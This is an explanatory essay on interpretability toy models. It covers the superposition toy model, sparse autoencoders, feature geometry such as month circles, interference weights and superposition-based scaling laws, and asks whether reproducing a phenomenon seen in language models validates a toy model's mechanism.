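# When an interpretability toy model is worth building: the advice to reproduce something seen in real language models

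## What is a toy model in interpretability, and what does the advice say?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, treats the network as a program that nobody wrote. Training fixes the weights, the numbers that determine what the network does, and the researcher works back from the weights to the algorithm. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, long had a team working towards a full account of this kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the old agenda as breaking models down into interpretable components and working out how these interact to produce behaviour. (During 2026 the team moved much of its effort to nearer-term safety problems.)

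Large language models are hard to interpret because they are enormous and their parts rarely have one clear meaning. Many researchers therefore begin with a toy model, a small network that they build themselves to study one thing about the large ones. It is easy to build an interesting toy model that has nothing to do with any model people use, so the advice is that a toy model is worth building when it reproduces something researchers have already observed in real models.

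### Activations, features and neurons

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. As it processes a text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone who has the model can print these numbers out, but they aren't labeled with what they represent. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that is very small by current standards, passes 768 of them per token from each layer to the next.

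Researchers hope to find features in those numbers. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gave an example in a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. Given the words "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", a model may represent that the text is in English, that it mentions a European landmark, and that the name of a city should come next.

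Most work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. If *a* is the list of activations and *d* is the direction for "European landmark", then the dot product *a* · *d* (the two lists multiplied entry by entry and summed) should be large when a landmark is present and close to zero when none is. Nanda's intuitive argument for the hypothesis is that networks consist of linear algebra, and about all a neuron can do with its input is project it onto directions and add.

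A neuron is a single entry in such a list. Interpretability would be much easier if every neuron represented one feature. This seems roughly true in image models, which have neurons for car wheels and neurons for cats. Language models have far more polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Nanda describes one that activates for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, for Barack Obama and for list variables in Python code, so a researcher learns little from knowing that it is active. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Anthropic's "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) studied this in very small networks.

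If neurons are the wrong unit, one can try to learn a better one. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set:

*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

There are more directions (*n*) than entries in *a*, and on any one input nearly all the *f*'s are zero. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises using many directions at once. Researchers hope that each *d* will be one feature.

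Researchers disagree about how well this works. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then cut the work back. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, still rate them as a powerful tool for discovering things nobody was looking for, but do not think they justify the effort the field has put into them. Contributors to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called them a valuable tool in June. Part of the trouble is that researchers have no independent list of a large language model's true features to check an autoencoder's directions against.

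### What counts as a toy model, and what people do with one

*TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to research areas in technical AI safety from the funder Open Philanthropy, gives the fullest published definition: a toy model is a "deliberately simplified neural network that mirrors specific aspects of large language models". It is typically very small, trained on a carefully constructed synthetic dataset, or idealised enough to analyse mathematically.

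A toy model can also have a simpler architecture. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that Anthropic researchers stripped all the layers of neurons out of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. They kept only one or two layers of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They could then see a link between the stripped-down model and even simpler models that they fully understood, such as the bigram model, which only memorises which word most often follows another.

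People build toy models for three rather different purposes, and the advice fits them unequally well.

One purpose of a toy model is to explain a phenomenon that researchers have seen in larger models. A small example is a 2025 note on interference weights in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's team publishes its work. Interference weights are, roughly, the connections between features that exist only because the features' directions overlap. The toy model produced weights with a distinctive pattern that the team had already seen in a study of sparse autoencoders. The team took the match as a sign that interference weights occur in real models too.

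Another purpose is practice at complete reverse engineering. Here the standard case is Nanda's study of a one-layer transformer that does addition modulo a fixed number, the arithmetic of a clock face on which 9 + 5 makes 2. He found that the network turns each number into a rotation around a circle. To add two numbers it composes the two rotations, using trigonometric identities of the kind

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

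and the wrap-around comes free, since a full turn of the circle leads back to the start. Nanda told The Inside View that of all the algorithms people have reported inside networks, this is the one he is most confident is really there. No one had to observe anything odd in a language model first. The attraction was that the whole computation is small enough to understand.

The remaining purpose is to test methods where the right answer is known. Other researchers had trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello and wanted to know whether it kept track of the board. Linear probes, which test for a single direction per fact, failed to find the black and white pieces, and only more complicated probes succeeded. This looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. But the true state of the board is available at every move, so Nanda could try other descriptions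 of it. He found that linear probes work well when they classify pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The original linear probes had been trained on the wrong variable. With a language model's representation of, say, sarcasm, it would be much harder to tell this kind of mistake from a real exception to the hypothesis.

Anthropic's team has also used toy models to examine transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that learn to imitate part of a network. One concern is that a transcoder might match the original's outputs but compute them differently, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. Another preliminary note in the Transformer Circuits Thread uses a toy model to give a concrete example of this problem.

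The same network can serve different purposes over time. Researchers first studied the modular addition network as an exercise in reverse engineering, and they now use it to test new techniques.

### The 2025 request for proposals

Open Philanthropy's definition comes from *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which has the most explicit statement of what a toy-model project should look like. In it, the funder offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 research areas, with typical grants of between $50,000 and $5 million and applications open until 15 April 2025. Open Philanthropy announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

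"Toy models for interpretability" was one of the 21 areas. Open Philanthropy starred eight areas that it was especially eager to fund and put a dagger on three for which it set a high bar, but toy models got neither mark. I would not read much into the marks, since the funder admitted that its list leaned towards areas its own evaluators knew.

The funder invited two kinds of project under this heading. Some would use a toy model to help explain a puzzle about the insides of language models. One suggested puzzle was feature splitting, in which a feature in one sparse autoencoder breaks up into several finer ones in a larger autoencoder. Another was in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Researchers disagree about whether the model really learns the task or only recognises which part of its training data the prompt resembles. A more open-ended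 suggestion was to generate data from hidden variables with a known causal graph, train a network on the data, and compare the network's internal structure with the graph.

The other projects would reverse engineer more small networks, such as networks that perform Bayesian updates on sequences, networks that implement finite automata or Boolean circuits, and tiny language models with only attention layers. Open Philanthropy sensibly wanted variety because so much work had followed the modular addition study that the field might be overfitting to one toy model and its close relatives.

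Someone who proposes to explain a phenomenon must state explicitly what it is and give clear reasons why it is important to understand. If the proposal is instead to reverse engineer a toy network, the network must be tractable and likely to teach researchers something new about how networks work inside. A connection to language models is only a "nice-to-have" in both cases. Ideally, projects on a phenomenon would eventually apply what the toy model has taught to language models, and a network chosen for reverse engineering would be related to language models "in some way".

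Benchmarks built around networks with known algorithms fell under a separate research area, where the funder preferred networks as similar to real ones as possible.

### Three demands in one piece of advice

A researcher following the advice to reproduce something seen in real models starts from an observation about large models, reproduces it in a small model, and then checks whether the explanation holds in the large ones. Open Philanthropy's text covers some of these steps more fully than others.

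| Demand | Project to explain a phenomenon | Project to reverse engineer a toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Start from an observation | Required in part: name the phenomenon and say why it matters | Not required |
| Reproduce it in the small model | Implied, but not a written condition | Not required |
| Go back and check the large model | Nice-to-have, "eventually" | Not required; some relation to language models is a nice-to-have |

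Open Philanthropy refers to unexplained phenomena in language models, which suggests that somebody has already seen them. But two of its example projects don't start from a firm observation that a toy model could reproduce. One explores when the linear representation hypothesis fails for transformers, though elsewhere in the same guide Open Philanthropy calls the evidence for nonlinear representations weak in language models and strong in other architectures. The other, the causal graph project, begins with a question about networks in general.

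The text can naturally be read as requiring a toy model to reproduce the phenomenon it is meant to explain. It is hard to see how a model could explain a phenomenon it doesn't show, and the definition mentions mirroring large models. But this requirement is an interpretation, because the written conditions cover the choice of topic and don't specify what result would count as success.

Nanda complained to The Inside View in 2023 that some people write detailed research proposals around toy models and never include a step to check that the same thing happens in real language models. He called this "a really crucial mistake". He said that real models are messy and that elegant hypotheses about them often turn out to be wrong.

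A more general argument also supports his view. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) describes the field as arguably nomothetic (looking for general laws) and compares it with cognitive science. Psychologists cannot study all of human cognition, so they study samples, which have long overrepresented English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. A toy model is a more extreme case of the same problem, because the researcher made the sample instead of drawing it from the population of interest, and so cannot assume that it is representative.

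Nanda's complaint implies that researchers must take a step that Open Philanthropy only hoped for. But his test does not require them to start from something they have already observed in a real model, and in the same interview he praised a discovery that met the test after starting in a toy model. Anthropic researchers first found induction heads in a two-layer toy model. These are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. The researchers then looked for them in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Nanda later found them in one with 70 billion. He counted this among the best vindications of studying tiny models.

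"Only build toy models that reproduce an observed phenomenon" is therefore stricter than what either of them published. Google DeepMind's team has since become more demanding too, but Nanda and colleagues ask that toy-model projects have a convincing goal and a task on which to measure progress towards it, not that they reproduce an observed phenomenon. An evaluator who applied the slogan literally would have to reject the modular addition study and the whole reverse-engineering half of Open Philanthropy's call.

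## How did "Toy Models of Superposition" explain a puzzle seen in real networks?

The puzzle was why some neurons stand for a single feature while many others, above all in language models, are polysemantic. In blinded experiments for *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that a person could quickly find a clear explanation for 35% of the neurons in ordinary language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a stricter test, in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity.

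The favoured explanation was the superposition hypothesis, since a network with more features than neurons must use some neurons to represent several features. But in June 2022 *Softmax Linear Units* still described this as a default view that people held because it seemed intuitively compelling, with little evidence behind it. Three months later, much the same team published *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which showed superposition appearing in a small network. They knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration.

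### The model

Imagine a very large network that has one neuron for every feature. Its activations form a list *x* of *n* numbers. The toy network has to squeeze this list into a shorter list *h* of *m* numbers and then rebuild the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. *W* is a table of weights with one column per feature, and the column *W*ᵢ is the direction that stands for feature *i*. To read feature *i* back out, the network takes the dot product of *h* with *W*ᵢ, which gives (before the ReLU)

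‖*W*ᵢ‖² *x*ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ) *x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ

The middle term is interference. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but only *m* directions can be in *m* dimensions.

Using the same *W* in both steps removes any doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. The bias *b* allows the network to output the average value of a feature that it doesn't store, and a negative bias can cut off small amounts of noise. Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU at the end because real networks apply some nonlinear function when they compute with features. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance *I*ᵢ of each feature:

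*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Elhage and colleagues had to create synthetic data. Each feature is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The density *p* = 1 − *S* is the probability that a feature is active.

This explanation rests on three assumptions about real features. The first is that features are sparse. Most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King, and most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head. The second is that there are more features than neurons. Language models store facts about little-known people, and there are presumably more such people than neurons in the model. The third is that features differ in importance. A detector for floppy ears greatly improves a classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart, while other detectors hardly improve it.

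These are reasonable guesses, though Elhage and colleagues said the even spread between 0 and 1 was arbitrary. In most of the experiments, the features are also independent and equally sparse, which is convenient but surely not true of language.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two equally important features (*I* = 1) and one dimension to store them in, and it can be worked out by hand.

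The network can share the dimension between the features by giving them opposite directions, *W* = (1, −1) with *b* = 0. Then *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the outputs are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). If only the first feature is active, both outputs are correct, because the ReLU turns the negative second one into zero. Errors arise only when both features are active, and then each output is off by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random numbers averages 1/6. Since there are two outputs and both features are active with probability *p*², the average total squared error from sharing is 2 × 1/6 × *p*² = *p*²/3.

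The model can instead store one feature perfectly and always output the mean, *p*/2, for the other. The loss is then the variance of that second feature, *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

| Density *p* | Share the dimension | Keep one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.0160 |
| 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

Sharing gives a lower error whenever *p* is below 4/7. At a density of 0.05, the error is about nineteen times smaller, because the two features are both active on only one input in 400. When both features are always active, sharing gives four times the error.

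Sharing helps only because of the ReLU. Without it, an active first feature would produce a negative reading for the second, and that error would remain in the output. The loss from sharing would then be 2*p*/3, the same as from storing nothing and always outputting zero.

Elhage and colleagues found the same effect in general form. Without the ReLU, the network is linear, and its loss has one term that rewards representing each feature and another that penalises every overlap between feature directions. In such a network, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active. As features become sparser, inputs with at most one active feature dominate the loss.

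### What training produced

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks to see whether gradient descent finds these solutions. In the simplest demonstration, five features of varying importance had to fit into two dimensions. With dense features, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. At a density of 0.2, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 0.1, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap positively, so the network learned slightly negative biases to cut off the resulting noise.

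The main experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with importance 0.7ⁱ, so that each feature mattered 70% as much as the one before. The baseline, a linear network, always stored the five most important features. The ReLU network did the same at density 1. As density fell, it began to store more features, starting with opposite pairs among the less important ones and only gradually involving the most important. A larger version with 80 features, 20 dimensions and importance 0.9ⁱ gave essentially the same result.

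A model can ignore a feature, store it in superposition or give it its own dimension, and the changes between these outcomes looked abrupt. To isolate the changes, the team went back to a model with two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's relative importance from 0.1 to 10 and the density from 1 down to 0.01, training ten networks at each setting and discarding the worst. The result resembles a phase diagram in physics, with a region for each outcome and mostly sharp borders.

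"Toy Models of Superposition" also compared the exact losses of the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and found that the best solution switches where two loss curves cross. The hand calculation above covers the case where both features matter equally. If the second feature has a relative importance *I* below 1, the same arithmetic puts the threshold at *p* = 4*I*/(2 + 5*I*). For a feature that matters a tenth as much as the other, sharing lowers the loss only when the density is below 0.16.

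Three outside groups, from Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, replicated the basic results. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood reported that the phase diagram looks quite different with activation functions other than ReLU. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without biases, and found another solution when the features are dense and both important, in which the network blurs them together by giving them nearly the same direction. With equal importance, this solution has a loss of *p*/3 − *p*²/4, the same as keeping only one feature, so the 4/7 threshold still holds. He also found that part of the transition is smooth, which explains a blurry patch in the published diagram.

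The strangest results came from 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. The team counted the stored features by summing the squares of all the weights, written ‖*W*‖², because ‖*W*ᵢ‖² is close to 1 for a stored feature and close to 0 for an ignored one. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found the same split in toy models with 1,000 features. Dividing the number of dimensions, *m*, by this count gives the dimensions per feature, *m*/‖*W*‖². This ratio stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of feature densities, where the features came in pairs pointing in opposite directions, although one would expect it to fall steadily as features become sparser.

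To see what individual features were doing, the team defined a dimensionality for each:

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

Here *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature in an opposite pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The measured values clustered at a few fractions that correspond to regular shapes: 3/4 for a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions), 2/3 for a triangle, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel each other arrange themselves on a sphere.

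Elhage and colleagues said this seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably in part a quirk of the setup. Identical, independent features are the most favourable case for neat geometry. When some features always occurred together, the network tended to put them at right angles, and it put features that never occurred together in opposite directions.

### Getting to neurons

The puzzle was about polysemantic neurons, and the basic model has none. Rotating *h* in any way, and the weights to match, leaves the outputs exactly the same. The individual entries of *h* therefore have no special status, and it makes no sense to ask what one of them means. They count as neurons in the relevant sense only if something singles them out, as a ReLU on the hidden layer does.

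The team's first attempt added that ReLU, so that *h* = ReLU(*Wx*), with 10 features, 5 neurons and importance 0.75ⁱ. When the density was above about 0.5, every neuron represented one feature. Between 0.2 and 0.5, three neurons had a feature each and the other two shared three features, and below about 0.08 all five were polysemantic. But the hidden ReLU wasn't useful in this network, because whenever possible, training pushed the neurons into the positive range, where a ReLU has no effect. The team considered this a significant weakness of the model.

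"Toy Models of Superposition" fixed the problem by choosing a task that needs the ReLU. The network had to output the absolute value of each feature, and the features could now be negative. An exact solution takes two neurons per feature, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and a network with three features and six neurons learned that solution. The paper then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, giving feature *i* an importance of 0.8ⁱ. At feature densities of 1 and 0.3, every neuron served a single feature. At 0.01, the neurons for the most important features were mostly monosemantic, while a number of others were highly polysemantic. At 0.001, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

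The middle case looks much like the observation that started the work, with clean and mixed neurons in the same layer. Many neurons in the toy network had one main feature with a large weight and a few secondary features with small weights. Such a neuron looks clean when judged only by the inputs that activate it most strongly. The team had seen the same pattern in language models, where a neuron's strongest activations often suggest a clear meaning but its weaker ones include other things.

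The absolute-value network also showed that a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues listed as an open question whether absolute value is typical of what language models compute.

### How far the explanation reached

"Toy Models of Superposition" showed that superposition arises in ordinary training without anyone building it in. Because the experimenters controlled the feature density themselves, they could also show that lowering it causes superposition, which nobody had been able to do in a language model.

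The evidence that this explanation applies to real networks is weaker. Besides the mixture of neurons, Elhage and colleagues pointed to two observations that fit their model. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, and in language models the first layer of neurons is extremely polysemantic. The toy model accounts for both if the features in those layers are especially sparse. That is plausible (a floppy ear is rarer than an edge), but it was a guess, since nobody had measured how dense or important the features of a real network are. The team also knew about these patterns before publishing the model, so it did not predict them in advance.

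"Toy Models of Superposition" says that superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons are likely to carry over to real networks, but is much less certain about the geometry. Overall, the paper says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### From the toy model to sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the obstacle, researchers can try to train networks without it, or accept it and work out the feature directions afterwards. Elhage and colleagues suggested both approaches, along with mixtures of the two. Avoiding superposition is easy in the toy model, where a penalty on the hidden activations removes it but raises the loss.

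The first option failed in language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, the team considered a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss drops to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours a neuron that responds to more than one feature.

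This argument depends on cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on. The toy model used squared error, which can remove the advantage of mixing. So polysemantic neurons have at least one possible cause that the 2022 experiments were not set up to reveal.

The second option led to sparse autoencoders. Elhage and colleagues had noted that finding the directions was a standard sparse coding problem, though an enormous one for a large model. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge worked on it in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They made artificial activations out of known directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and trained an autoencoder on them. To their slight surprise, it recovered the true directions almost completely, even when they gave it up to eight times as many slots as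 it needed. The results on a small language model looked quite different, and they couldn't tell why because the true directions were unknown.

Bricken and colleagues got further with a one-layer language model that had 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its activations and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. A member of the team scored features and neurons without knowing which was which, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where a 0 meant that he could not even form a hypothesis about the neuron. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. No single neuron was similarly specific to Arabic script.

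In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoders had up to 34 million features each, and many of these responded to the same concept across languages and in images as well as text.

This partly confirms the toy model. If language models store many sparse features in superposition, a search for sparse directions should find many that make sense, and it did. But a sparse autoencoder returns many sparse directions whatever it is trained on. Reassuringly, when Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights at random, they could make sense of few features beyond those that respond to a single token. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found that the usual quality scores are broadly similar for random and trained models, so good scores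 alone are weak evidence for the toy model.

Effects on the model's output are better evidence. Removing the Arabic feature made the language model worse at predicting Arabic text, even though the autoencoder was trained without any information about the model's output. The model therefore probably uses the feature's direction, but this doesn't show that it has run out of dimensions and is packing features the way the toy network does. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to language models and still described superposition as one hypothesised cause of polysemanticity.

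The disappointing results are just as hard to interpret. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that when the feature named after the Golden Gate Bridge is active, it is usually responding to something unrelated to the bridge. Google DeepMind's team, which has cut back its work on autoencoders, now recommends in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers try the simplest methods first. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on that change, Nanda (2025) cited work on Claude in which simple steering (adding a direction to the activations) did better than more complex methods.

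Those complaints are about autoencoders as a tool. Superposition could be everywhere in language models even if autoencoders are a poor way to undo it or an inefficient way to make models safer.

Bricken and colleagues concluded from feature splitting that superposition in real models is denser and more structured than in the toy model. Features in a language model are often strongly correlated and push the output in similar directions. The toy experiments included features that switch on together, but not features with similar effects on the output. The most useful check would be to measure the density of real features and see whether it falls in the range where the toy model predicts sharing. Autoencoders provide such measurements, but these are only as good as the directions the autoencoder has found.

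## Does reproducing a phenomenon show that the toy model has the right mechanism?

Reproducing a phenomenon does not by itself show that the toy model has the right mechanism. A toy model and a language model may produce the same pattern through different mechanisms. For example, networks trained with cross-entropy can learn polysemantic neurons without any superposition.

A match between a toy model and real models is stronger evidence for the mechanism if it could easily have failed. A researcher who adjusts a toy model until its plots resemble the real ones has learned little more than that the mechanism can produce the pattern. Deriving a number from the toy model first and then finding it in real models is better evidence. Changing the supposed cause in a real model and seeing the effect change as predicted is better still.

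### Circles and clusters

The geometry of the 2022 superposition model does not match that of language models. Its features form pentagons and opposite pairs, while language models place the months on a circle in calendar order and cluster features with related meanings.

Jake Mendel, who later co-wrote Open Philanthropy's guide to research areas, made this objection in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024). Suppose someone describes a model's activations by listing every feature in plain words and saying that any nearly orthogonal arrangement of them will do. If superposition fully explained the activations, a second person could build an equally good set from this description. But the copy would lose the circular arrangement that puts the months in order, and Mendel thought that models probably use such information. He suspected that researchers noticed circles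 first only because they are easy to plot, and that models contain much more structure of this kind.

Mendel allowed that the superposition hypothesis could take correlations between features into account, but he thought an ordered circle needed more than correlations. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that correlations are enough to produce one. They kept the 2022 autoencoder but replaced its invented data with text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their features are the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding stop-words such as "the". Each of the 1.6 million training examples covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and records only which of those words occur there. The researchers therefore know the true features, and the correlations between them come from real text.

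Correlation can make interference helpful. If two features always have the same value *x* and must share a single dimension, storing them in opposite directions is useless because the two values always cancel, even though that arrangement is best for rare independent features. But if both features have the weight 1/√2, each output is ½*x* + ½*x* = *x*, where half comes from the feature itself and half from interference. In the Wikipedia data, "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas" in a similar way, while the ReLU and a negative bias keep "Christmas" from appearing in every text about December.

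More generally, if the data vary along at most *m* independent directions, a linear autoencoder with *m* dimensions can reconstruct them exactly by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The interference that feature *i* receives is then (1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)*x*ᵢ, which is exactly the part of the signal that its own short vector does not reconstruct.

Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, favours the PCA solution. A network that filters out interference needs a vector of length about 1 for each feature it stores, so storing all 10,000 words takes a total squared weight of about 10,000. The PCA solution takes only *m*, or 200 in a network with 200 dimensions.

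At 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions, where there was more room to keep words apart, but they came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months lay on a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" pointing towards the months they occur with. A linear decoder recovered the months almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.98), so they do not need the ReLU. Most words do need it, since in an 800-dimensional network 522 words passed a looser version of the linear test and another 4,073 were recoverable only with a nonlinear decoder.

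This corrects the toy model's geometry, but it doesn't show that language models have circles for the same reason. PCA on the raw word counts already puts the months on a circle without training a network, so any method that roughly preserves the main correlations will reproduce it. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a circle in a small transformer, but they had trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, which is close to the autoencoder's task. They also point out that modular addition networks learn circles to do the calculation, from inputs with no correlations, so finding a circle isn't enough to identify its cause.

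Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle without assuming any shortage of dimensions. They start from the observation that how often two months occur near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. Word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from such counts, capture the dominant patterns in the table of co-occurrences. When the table has this symmetry, those patterns are sine and cosine waves over the year. The *n*th pair of waves has an amplitude proportional to

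√(*σ* / (1 + *σ*²π²*n*²))

where *σ* describes how slowly co-occurrence falls off with distance. The slowest wave is the largest and draws the circle, and the faster ones add ripples to it. The predicted curves agreed well with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal representations of a large language model.

Both accounts attribute the circle to word statistics, but they differ on whether it survives when the model has many dimensions. As dimensions are added to the autoencoder, the vectors for the months move to right angles and the circle disappears. In the derivation by Karkada and colleagues, the circle remains even when the embeddings have as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. Each account is probably right about its own training task. Overlap doesn't help an autoencoder that has enough dimensions, whereas a word-embedding model has to reproduce the correlations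 however many dimensions it has. Neither paper establishes whether a language model is more like the autoencoder or the word-embedding model.

Karkada and colleagues also tried changing the cause by deleting every co-occurrence between two months from a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle (leaving out "May", which is ambiguous), because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season. This is closer to a causal test than comparing plots, but the experiment used a word-embedding model, and nobody retrained a language model on text altered in the same way.

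### Interference weights

The match is weaker in Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, which sets plots from toy models beside plots from the one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. One pair of plots shows the distribution of weights. In the language model, these weights connect a feature for Hebrew text to the possible next tokens. Another pair compares the weights of two separately trained models. The meaningful weights agree across the two models, and the rest look like noise.

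The first toy model had 100 features, 20 dimensions and a feature density of 0.02. Olah and colleagues treated the 2022 autoencoder as a circuit that should connect each feature only to itself. Of its 10,000 effective weights, the entries of *W*ᵀ*W*, only the 100 on the diagonal make these connections. The rest are interference weights. The plots looked much like those from real models, but the team had stopped training early because this improved the resemblance. In a version trained to convergence, the interference weights became more structured. In a related network with a density of 0.25, they settled at values matching the angles of a pentagon.

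The first toy model did not match the language model's feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In that feature, the real and interference weights overlap in size, so no simple cutoff separates them. To reproduce this, the team trained a second toy model to approximate ReLU(*Ax* + *v*), where *A* is a random table of connections and every entry of *v* is −0.1. The model represented 128 features in 16 dimensions, with a feature density of 0.3. The features came in eight blocks. Connections existed only within a block, and a tenth of those were non-zero.

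Olah and colleagues wanted settings in which real and interference weights overlap and two training runs neither reach the same ideal arrangement nor split into two sharply different solutions. They also wanted the network to be fully trained. They found settings that met every condition except full training.

The team chose the early stopping and the block structure because they gave the right plots, so the plots are not independent evidence for those choices. Language models may well be undertrained in a similar sense, but the note includes no separate measurement of this. It shows that superposition can produce such plots, and Olah and colleagues claim little more. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

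### Loss and width

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore asked whether superposition could explain the exponent, and they derived a value for it that measurements of other people's models could disprove.

They gave the features of the 2022 model unequal frequencies, typically proportional to 1/*i*^α for the *i*th most common feature. They also used weight decay, or its opposite, to control how much superposition the network learned. With little superposition, the network stores only the most common features, and the loss comes from the features it leaves out. In the ideal case the loss falls as 1/*m*^(α−1), so the exponent depends on the data.

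With strong superposition, the network stores every feature and the loss comes from overlaps. The squared error grows with the squared overlap, which averages at least about 1/*m* when many unit vectors share *m* dimensions. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss if the feature frequencies aren't too unequal (α below about 1.5). In toy networks with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three quite different frequency distributions.

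To compare this with language models, the team treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Token frequencies follow a power law with α near 1, so the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/*m*. The team measured the loss of four open model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) on four text collections and fitted

*L* = *C*/*m*^a + constant

The models ranged from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and the fitted exponent *a* was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

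This is much better evidence than a pair of similar plots. The toy model had no setting tuned to the language models' losses, and an exponent of 0.5 would have counted against it. But the fit needed 18 parameters, including 16 constants, one for each combination of model family and text collection, and the fitted exponent of 0.91 is more than two margins of error below 1. The squared overlaps between token directions also roughly followed 1/*m*, but the data were so noisy that the team did not fit a line. Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/*m*, so this is weak evidence about what training has done.

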